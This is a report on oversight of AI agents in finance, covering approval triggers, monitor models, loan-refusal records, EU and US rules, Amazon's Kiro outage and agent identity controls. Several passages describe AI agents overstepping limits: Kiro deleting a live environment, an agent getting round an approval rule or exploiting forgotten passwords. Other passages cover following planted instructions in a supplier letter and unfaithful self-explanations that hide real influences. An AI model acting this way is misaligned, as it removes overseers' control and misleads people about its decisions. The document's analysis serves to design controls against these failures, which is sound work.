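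The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk at financial institutions, which would also cover AI agents. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when assessing a firm's risk.

### Which texts bind

| Text | Status | Effect on an AI agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Binding on US brokers and dealers | The firm must be able to recreate a changed or deleted record. Nobody has to approve the change |
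| FINRA Rules 3110 and 2210 | Binding on FINRA's members | A principal reviews transactions and generally approves retail communications before use |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Advice | Lists risks and controls for a firm to consider |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | The firm sets its own triggers for human approval |
| FCA paper of October 2026 | Examples of how to meet existing rules, which do bind | The firm should be able to show meaningful oversight and name who is accountable |
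| MAS guidelines | Not an offence to depart from them, but MAS may weigh it | The firm manages the risks of agents along with other AI |

The FSB describes its sound practices for AI adoption as a voluntary menu that sets no international standard, and it reminds firms that following them does not excuse a breach of local law. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors, because they bring together expectations that several major regulators already hold. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises firms to compare their own arrangements with the practices and to keep a central inventory of their AI.

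British firms have a more immediate reason to take the advice seriously, because the FCA can act against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The October paper creates no new obligation, but a manager who let an agent release payments with no trigger for human approval would find it harder to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

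### The cost of asking a person

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and other capital markets firms, commented on the draft in July. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices based on principles rather than prescriptive. Cost is one good reason to want that flexibility, because paying a person to check software can easily cost more than the software itself.

Suppose a bank's agent prepares 2,000 supplier payments a day for 50 cents each. If a reviewer spends three minutes on every payment, the reviews take 100 hours a day. At $50 an hour, they cost $2.50 per payment, or 83% of the variable cost. If reviewers check only the riskiest 5% of payments, the reviews take five hours and cost $250 a day, or 20% of the variable cost.

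Whether a bank can safely let an agent make payments without approval for each one depends on the size of the payments and the agent's error rate. If a reviewer catches half of all errors and the bank would otherwise lose the whole amount, a $2.50 review of an $800 payment pays for itself only when more than one such payment in 160 is wrong. For a $40,000 payment, the threshold is one in 8,000. A bank that knows its agent's error rate can use this calculation to set an amount above which every payment needs approval. The share of errors that reviewers catch is harder to know, and only experiments can measure it.

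An amount is not enough by itself. If the limit is $25,000, an agent that follows a fraudster's instructions could split $100,000 into five payments of $20,000, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total to each supplier. Many compliance-sensitive records have no amount at all. A bank or broker might therefore set triggers like these:

| What the agent wants to do | What triggers approval | Who decides |
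|---|---|---|
| Pay $900 to a supplier the firm has paid for years | Nothing, unless the day's payments to that supplier exceed the limit | Nobody beforehand. Staff check a sample later |
| Pay $40,000 to the same supplier | The amount | A supervisor |
| Change the supplier's account number | The type of record, even if no payment is due | A supervisor, after calling a number already on file |
| Change a customer's investment objective | The type of record | The customer confirms it, and the adviser approves it |
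| Open customer files unrelated to the task | A step outside the agent's scope | Access rights block it, and staff receive an alert |

The change of account number needs approval even though it moves no money, as the Baltimore fraud showed.

The FSB accepts much of the industry's argument. It expects more of large, complex firms and critical functions than of small firms and low-risk uses, and it lists resource effectiveness among the factors in choosing a form of oversight. This is a fair response to concerns about cost, but it leaves each firm to judge its own risk, and a firm under pressure to save money has an incentive to set its limits high. An independent team should therefore set the limits, or at least test them against past errors. The FSB similarly advises firms to let staff who did not design a system monitor it after deployment.

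### AI that monitors AI

Scaling approval to risk does not solve the problem of agents that work alone for long periods. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has said publicly that the bank plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours (The Asian Banker, 2026). He added that agents able to run longer were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and a bank that stopped it for approval at each one would lose most of the benefit.

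The FSB's draft allows for AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Software can monitor an agent continuously and alert people, who then respond. The FSB says monitoring may have to be done this way in some cases, though the firm and its staff remain ultimately accountable. Securities regulators are considering similar methods. The Asian Banker reports that a toolkit published in May 2026 by IOSCO, their international body, includes "AI as a judge", in which one model assesses another's output.

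A monitor can replace an approval only if it can hold actions before they take effect. If it holds only suspicious payments for a supervisor to review, she also has fewer requests to check and can spend more than three minutes on each.

The monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. The FSB's draft warns that dependence on a few providers and shared models could lead financial institutions to behave alike in a downturn, and two systems inside one bank can have the same problem. In the accounting tests, two models from different developers made the same error from the same source. A monitor that reads the supplier's letter may also follow the instructions hidden in it. The bank can reduce both problems by having the monitor compare the pending account number with those used for earlier payments to the supplier, without seeing the letter. An ordinary rule can do this without a language model,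 at almost no cost.

The bank must also keep records of the monitor. An auditor who asks why nobody reviewed a false payment will need the monitor's version, its threshold on the day of the payment, the score it gave the payment and the name of the person who last changed the threshold.

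## Recording the reasons for a refused loan

When an AI agent pays the wrong account, the unpaid supplier will usually complain. A rejected loan applicant often cannot tell whether anything went wrong, because she sees only the lender's letter. The lender's records have to let an examiner or a court reconstruct the decision, and they have to supply reasons that the applicant can check and dispute.

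### One refused application

Suppose Elena Marsh applies to an American lender for a $15,000 loan in March 2026. The lender uses a scorecard, a formula that awards points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. It approves applications that score 620 or more and refuses those below 600, and a loan officer decides the rest. An AI agent reads her payslips, enters her income and later drafts the letter telling her the decision, but it does not calculate the score or make the decision.

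Marsh's payslips show an income of $4,000 a month. She also reports $600 a month from renting out a room but sends no evidence. With the new loan, her debt payments would be $1,840 a month, or 46% of her documented income. She scores 605, so her application goes to a loan officer called Hale. He asks for the room's lease, receives nothing and refuses the loan.

| Item | What the lender records |
|---|---|
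| Application | $15,000, complete on 2 March |
| Inputs | Income of $4,000, debt payments of $1,840 and the other facts scored, each with its source document |
| Document reading | The agent's identity and model version, the income it extracted, and the payslips |
| Score | 605 on 3 March, from scorecard version 4.2, with the points for each factor |
| Cut-offs | Approve at 620, refuse below 600, officer decides in between. Who set these limits, and when |
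| Human review | Hale, 10 March. Opened the payslips and credit report, asked for the lease, received nothing, refused |
| Reasons | Debt payments high for her income, card balances high for her limits, rental income not verified |
| Notice | The exact letter sent on 12 March |

The cut-offs belong in Marsh's record because the lender may change them. If it lowered the pass mark to 600 next year, an examiner who knew only the new figure would conclude that the lender should have approved her.

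The record also lets the lender work out what would have changed the result. If Hale could have counted the $600, her debt payments would have been 40% of her income. The scorecard would have given her 110 points instead of 90 for her debt-to-income ratio, so she would have scored 625 and the lender would have approved the loan without a review.

### Specific and accurate reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B details the lender's duties. A lender that refuses a consumer must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough.

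The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A true statement can therefore still break the rule. Marsh may have moved house four months ago, but the lender cannot give that as a reason unless the scorecard included it or Hale considered it.

A lender that uses a scorecard needs a method for converting an applicant's points into reasons for refusal. The commentary allows various methods and describes two. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with the average for all applicants.

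| Factor | Marsh | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 90 | 135 | 140 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 100 | 125 | 130 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 115 | 125 | 160 |
| Age of oldest account | 120 | 125 | 140 |
| Time in current job | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 605 | 630 | 690 |

Both methods make debt payments the main reason for refusing Marsh's loan. Her next largest shortfall is 25 points for card balances when she is compared with the average for applicants who just passed, but 45 points for a late payment when she is compared with the average for all applicants. A lender that gives two scored reasons would send her a different letter under each method, and either letter would be lawful. An examiner can check the letter only if the lender kept the averages and recorded which method it used.

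When a score falls into a middle band and a person then refuses the loan, the commentary requires the notice to give reasons from both the score and that person's judgement. A letter generated from the score alone would leave out Hale's reason, the missing lease, which is the one problem Marsh could fix in an afternoon.

Regulation B's sample form has boxes to tick for reasons such as "unable to verify income", but none for high card balances. An agent that drafts letters could easily pick the nearest box and give an inaccurate reason. The lender can prevent this by filling in the letter from the recorded reasons and rejecting any draft that gives other reasons. Because the lender used Marsh's credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

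For consumer loans, the lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application, and the notice for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. In Marsh's case, that is until 12 April 2028. She can sue for up to five years after a violation, so a lender that deletes the file on the first permitted day may later have to defend a decision it can no longer explain. The retention rule clearly covers the payslips and the income figure. It is less clear whether it covers the agent's prompt and model version, but without them the lender could not investigate a misreading.

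### American guidance since 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules against many lenders, explained in two circulars how they apply to AI. In 2022 it told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it warned them against using the sample form's reasons when those did not match the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

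Lenders' duty to give accurate reasons did not change. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that this duty comes from Regulation B, which the CFPB amended in 2026 without changing this part. The rule's summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026.

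Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. The bureau now holds that the Act does not allow claims on this basis, which gives lenders less reason to keep statistics on how a model treats different groups. Discarding those statistics would be risky, because Guda and colleagues note that similar state laws still apply and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

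On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise banks also replaced guidance on models that dated from 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes sound practice for testing and managing banks' statistical models. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, then compare its predictions with what happened. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes should challenge the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

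Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. One of the agencies, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other kinds of AI. At a large bank, it would cover Marsh's scorecard but not the agent that read her payslips. If her payslips had shown $4,600 and the agent had read $4,000, the scorecard would have worked as tested and still produced the wrong score. A bank should therefore test the agent's reading of documents as carefully as it tests the scorecard. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, stresses that agents remain subject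 to the agencies' general expectations on risk management. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own case and contest the result.

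Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

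The SCHUFA ruling matters for record-keeping because two companies hold the evidence. The agency knows how it calculated the score, and the lender knows how much weight it gave the score. Guda and colleagues warn that the ruling brings the whole scoring process under the GDPR, including any transfer of personal data to a model hosted outside Europe.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this standard, because an ordinary person could not understand it. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims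 a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A European lender in Marsh's case could meet much of this duty by telling her that proof of the rental income would have raised her score from 605 to 625. It could tell her this only if it had kept the scorecard version and the points for each factor.

Hale's review could take the decision outside Article 22, but only if it was real. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Hale's request for the lease is good evidence that he considered the data. A record of only his login and the time would be much weaker evidence, as it is for the manager who approves a journal entry. Even a real review might not take the decision outside Article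 22 if the score came from an outside agency and Hale usually followed it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then be more certain that they may automate refusals. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so lenders would still need a record that a person could review. A revised consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers ask for a person to explain and review an automated credit assessment.

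### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, except AI used to detect fraud. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so a scorecard with rules written by staff may fall outside the Act. A scoring model that learned from past loans is much more likely to meet this definition.

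The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, giving providers and lenders more time to comply.

| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| Logs, human oversight and deployers' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in products that EU safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |
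| Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private lender's system already on the market before the 2027 date comes under the Act only if its design is significantly changed afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting these duties, though the GDPR and financial law would still apply.

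Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after launch and monitor its operation. The article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 12*, lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For credit scoring, the Act states only the log's purposes, and the provider chooses the entries. A log of times, inputs and scores might therefore satisfy Article 12 without containing the reasons for refusing a loan.

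The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy.

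Article 14 requires a second person only when a remote biometric system identifies someone. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. A European lender therefore does not need two people to refuse a loan, and the Act does not require a person to approve each refusal in advance. Hale's review is the lender's own choice, or a way of meeting other rules.

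The lender must show that oversight exists. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof. It lists better evidence, including the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the other documents that financial law requires. Six months is very short for a loan. A log kept only for the minimum period would be gone by mid-September 2026 for an application like Marsh's, and many applicants will not have complained by then.

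When a decision draws on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system and significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the right could cover a refusal that a person like Hale made with the help of a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so in a fully automated case the applicant would usually rely on the GDPR.

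It is unclear when this right starts to apply to loans. The July amendment did not delay Article 86 itself, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still shows the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the amendment did delay the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and it exempts older systems unless someone significantly changes them. A lender could therefore argue that an applicant has no right to an Article 86 explanation of a decision made today. Keeping the reasons is still safer, since an applicant can ask for much the same information under other laws.

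*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must tell people enough to challenge a decision effectively. Telling Marsh that "an AI system assessed your financial profile" would not help her find the missing lease.

### Agents that check customers

Before a lender scores an applicant, it has to establish who she is, which is called "know your customer" (KYC). Guda and colleagues describe AI agents that do this work for an American consumer credit product. Before the agents, automated rules and human reviewers handled about 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the company could not always reconstruct why it had refused someone.

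In the new process, one agent coordinates four checks, which cover the identity document, credit bureau data, the policy on bank payments and whether the applicant needs further verification. Each check returns its result in a fixed format, and the coordinating agent combines the results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject the applicant, with reasons. About four in five cases finished the same day. People completed the rest within a week.

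The company had logs from the start, but staff could not match log entries to applicants. It fixed this by requiring every action to include the applicant's case number, which let internal auditors trace a refusal to each document and policy behind it. Developers had to change and retest every connected tool, so including the case number from the beginning would have taken much less work.

In a separate failure, the agents followed an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new version for their use. Internal audit found the problem, which the company's own monitoring had missed. The order of events is uncertain because one passage describes the approval step as the cause of the delay and another describes it as the remedy. The lender's record should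 include both the policy version that the agent used and the version in force on the day of the decision.

The results are weak evidence that agents make good decisions. The paper describes one unnamed deployment with confidential records and reports no error rate, so the four-in-five figure for same-day results measures only speed. Referred cases could take up to a week, which is longer than the old typical time. About one in nine legitimate applicants could not enter the process because they lacked two working contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address. Including them lowers the share of applicants who got a same-day result to about 71%.

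The paper also proves that a check of the log succeeds exactly when five conditions hold: every step carries the case number, agents use only permitted tools, agents use only current policies, no personal data reaches the model, and staff can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision. The proof assumes that no tool or model call bypasses the logging and that nobody can alter the log. According to the paper, a complete record can still document a wrong decision.

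### When the model explains itself

In the published design, a language model runs inside the component that returns both the decision and the factors given for it. If the model writes those factors, the log will preserve them accurately, but they may not be what produced the decision.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, by predicting likely words, so the explanation need not match the calculation behind the earlier answer. If a model refused Marsh a loan, its explanation might include "high debt payments" simply because refusal letters often do.

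Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct choice was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. On questions about social bias, the models also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Developers have since replaced these models, so a lender would need to test the one it uses.

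There are grounds for holding software to a higher standard than a loan officer like Hale. An examiner can ask Hale about the lease and check whether he requested it, and has only one person's habits to examine. A model that produces false reasons may put them in thousands of letters. It is still fair to object that people also invent reasons after the fact, and that the law accepts a loan officer's stated reasons.

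The safest design for a lender is to have a language model read documents such as payslips and a scorecard calculate the result. Staff can then take the reasons for a refusal directly from the scorecard's points and check what the model read against the documents.

More complex scoring models need an extra step because factors can interact. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant 700. High debt payments alone lower the score by 40 and high card balances alone lower it by 20, but together they lower it by 100. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide this 100-point drop by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Debt payments lower the score by 40 if added first and 80 if added second, so their share is 60. Card balances lower it by 20 or 60, so their share is 40. These shares depend on which applicant is treated as typical, so the lender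 has to record that choice.

If a language model does make the decision, the lender can test the stated reason by changing one input at a time. It might run Marsh's application 20 times unchanged and 20 times with debt payments at 40% of her income. If the model refuses 19 of the first set and four of the second, the ratio clearly mattered. If it refuses 18 of each, the ratio was probably not a principal reason, even if the model gave it as one. Changing only her name or address could reveal discrimination. The lender should run these tests when it makes the decision and keep the results, because the model's developer may withdraw that version before the 25 months are over.

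## Amazon's December 2025 outage

The agent in Elena Marsh's case could read payslips and draft letters but not decide her loan. A company can instead give an agent all of its user's permissions. According to the Financial Times, Amazon did this with its coding tools, and in December 2025 one of them deleted part of a working system without needing a second person's approval.

### Two accounts of the outage

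Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing division, and Kiro is its AI agent for writing and running code. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

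The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's explanation that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that a change like this would normally require. The newspaper also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

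Amazon accepts that an interruption took place but disputes the cause. It blamed user error and a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

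The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Kiro was able to delete the environment because a role had too many permissions, and nobody stopped it because there was no second approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The new rule is not an admission that AI was at fault, because peer review would also stop a careless engineer, though The Decoder finds the rule hard to reconcile with a simple user error. Amazon's statement does not specify whether the reviewer checks each change or only the request for access. If only the request is reviewed, an agent could still make a destructive change once the engineer had access.

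In March 2026, the Financial Times also linked AI tools to outages on Amazon's retail site. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper reported that Amazon had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal document. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed the tool's inaccurate advice. It also said it had introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

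The December outage involved no regulated records. Cost Explorer displays spending, and neither account mentions a change to an invoice or a ledger. The case is still relevant because accounting software controls access in much the same way, with roles that list what each login may do and extra approvals for riskier actions. If the deleted environment had run a ledger, the company's auditor would have wanted to know why one engineer and an agent could delete it.

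### How the second person disappears

An access rule determines who may act. When an engineer tries to delete an environment, the software allows it only if her role permits the deletion. A two-person rule also requires a second person to agree. The software has to check the two rules separately, because an engineer whose role permits the deletion may still need a colleague's agreement.

If an agent uses the engineer's permissions, the access check works as designed and allows the deletion because her role permits it. The two-person rule then holds only if other software enforces it. Many teams rely partly on habit, such as asking a colleague to look at a risky change first. An agent that goes straight from a plan to a deletion skips that step, and it may work too quickly for anyone to notice.

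Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this would not have replaced a second person's approval, because the engineer who gave the instruction would also have answered the request. The request could have let her stop a plan she had not intended, but neither account establishes whether she saw one before the deletion.

### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the clerk with the $48,200 invoice is called Okafor and her supervisor is called Brandt. This time the supplier's letter is genuine, and Okafor asks the agent to update the account number. The firm could let the agent borrow Okafor's login, give it a service account (a login for software) that the whole department shares, or give it an identity of its own. The same edit would then appear in the log in three ways:

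| How the agent gets access | What the agent can do | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor's login | Everything Okafor can do | 14:02, Okafor, account changed from …3310 to …8842 |
| Shared service account | Everything any user of the agent might need | 14:02, finance-bot, account changed from …3310 to …8842 |
| Its own identity, on behalf of Okafor | Only what both Okafor and the agent are allowed to do | 14:02, agent AP-7 for Okafor, account changed from …3310 to …8842 |

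If the agent uses Okafor's login, the arrangement is the one the Financial Times described at AWS. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log from such an arrangement cannot show whether the employee started the action, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. This creates the risk of a dispute like the one over Horizon, and a dishonest clerk can also type the number herself and blame the agent.

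The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes widely used security standards, objects to this design for the same reason. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that agents running commands with a user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. The post acknowledges that the design is common because running an agent on an employee's own computer, under her account, is quick and convenient, and many developers prefer to work that way.

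With a shared service account, the log separates the agent from Okafor but contains no person's name. The firm could compare the time of the edit with the agent's chat history, but this fails if several clerks were using the agent in the same minute.

The shared account also has to hold the rights of everyone who uses it. A trainee who is only allowed to read supplier files could ask the agent to change an account number, and the supplier system would allow it because finance-bot has that right. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone uses a program with more rights than they have to act for them. Firms often increase the risk by giving the account a permanent key. NIST notes that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a settings file can act as the agent.

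**Its own identity.** The agent has its own login and its own list of rights. When it works for Okafor, the system allows only actions that appear on both lists:

| Action | Okafor | Agent AP-7 | AP-7 working for Okafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare a payment | Up to $50,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| Read payroll files | No | Yes, for the payroll team | No |
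| Delete a supplier | Yes | No | No |

The last row is relevant to Amazon's defence. If Kiro had worked under its own identity with no right to delete environments, it could not have deleted one, even though the misconfigured role would still have let the engineer do so by hand. Amazon is right that any tool could have exposed the faulty role, but narrower rights for the agent would still have limited the damage.

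### How delegation works

Firms can already build much of this with OAuth, a standard for letting one program act for a user without giving it the user's password. The firm's login service issues a token, a signed piece of data that can contain Okafor's identity, the agent's identity, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time. The supplier system verifies the signature and refuses any action not on the list. NIST's August post describes newer specifications that let a token cover one detailed action. Others aim to reduce authority as one agent passes work to another.

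The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation. This would let an auditor link each entry to the exact model that prepared it. A white paper presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also proposes a framework in which users delegate limited authority to an agent and keep a clear chain of accountability.

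Giving an agent its own identity can create a new problem, however, because accounting software often checks only that the preparer and the approver of a change are different users. If AP-7 prepares the new account number and Okafor approves it, the change passes this check even though only one person has taken part. The software therefore has to treat Okafor as the preparer of anything the agent does for her.

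The same problem can occur with the approver. If Brandt lets an agent use her login to clear her approval queue, the log will show Okafor and Brandt even if neither of them read the letter. The system can reject an agent's approval only if it can tell the agent from Brandt, so enforcing a two-person rule, like keeping an accurate log, requires separate identities.

### Where to enforce the approval

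A firm might add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "never change a supplier's bank details without a supervisor's approval". The agent would probably obey it most of the time, but it might accept a forged letter containing the sentence "Brandt approved this change on Monday". It might also get around the rule by creating a second entry for the same supplier with the new account number.

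The check is stronger in the software around the model, because ordinary code can pause the agent until someone clicks. Kiro's request for authorisation is a check of this kind. However, Amazon says users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the person the check should restrain may be able to relax it. The check also covers only actions that go through that software.

The system that holds the record is the safest place, since every change has to pass through it, whether a clerk, an agent or a thief with a stolen password makes the request. In the supplier example, it could work like this:

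1. AP-7 submits the new account number with its token. The supplier system stores the change as pending and leaves the old number in use.
2. The system calculates a fingerprint of the supplier's name, the old number and the new number, using a hash like the ones in Spain's invoice records.
3. Brandt logs in to the supplier system herself. She sees the pending values directly from the system, without a summary by the agent, calls the supplier on a known number and approves the change.
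4. The system checks that Brandt is a person, that she is not Okafor, that she has the right to approve and that the fingerprint still matches.
5. The system makes the change itself. Neither Okafor nor AP-7 ever has the right to write the new number directly.

| Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Agent AP-7, model version 3, for Okafor | Proposed change from …3310 to …8842, letter attached |
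| 14:31 | Brandt | Called supplier, approved change from …3310 to …8842 |
| 14:31 | Supplier system | Applied the approved change |

Even if the agent ignores its instructions, it can only submit a request. The firm must also close the other routes to the record, including direct access to the database and the creation of new supplier entries. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten password that gives it more.

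An approval requirement can delay urgent repairs, because an engineer fixing a failed system at three in the morning may have no colleague awake to approve the work. Firms usually handle this with emergency access that expires quickly, triggers an alert and requires a review the next day. Emergency access replaces a preventive control with a detective one, so it is better suited to servers the firm can rebuild than to payments it cannot recover.

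Too many approval requests also weaken the control. NIST's August post compares them to a login attack in which a thief keeps sending prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It mentions approving a "flight plan" for an agent's actions in advance as a way to reduce requests. This can work if the system refuses every step outside the plan. Approving a vague plan to "repair the cost tool" would be a poor safeguard, since an agent could treat deleting the environment as part of the repair.

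### NIST's dual-authorisation control

NIST has had a control for this problem since well before AI agents. Its catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, includes dual authorisation, also called two-person control, under which a system carries out commands chosen by the organisation only after two authorised people approve them. Related versions cover changing system components, deleting backups and deleting audit logs. The version for system changes is the closest match to the Amazon case.

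The dual authorisation control places the check in the system, and because it refers to individuals, an agent's approval should not count as one of the two. But the control is optional for most organisations that use the catalogue. Federal agencies have to work from *SP 800-53*, but NIST's standard selections of controls leave out dual authorisation, even for the most sensitive systems. Private firms can ignore the catalogue unless a contract or another rule requires it. NIST also cautions against two-person control where a delay could endanger the public or the environment.

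NIST's work on agents is less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, consists largely of questions, including how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions, and how to keep a tamper-proof log that leads back to that approval. Software deployment, the kind of work Kiro was doing, is one of its three possible test cases. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said the agency had received about 650 emailed responses. He said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project.

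In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which apply to any software that uses such tokens. The following month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary access and a log that it cannot alter. People should be involved when the stakes rise. The principles also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

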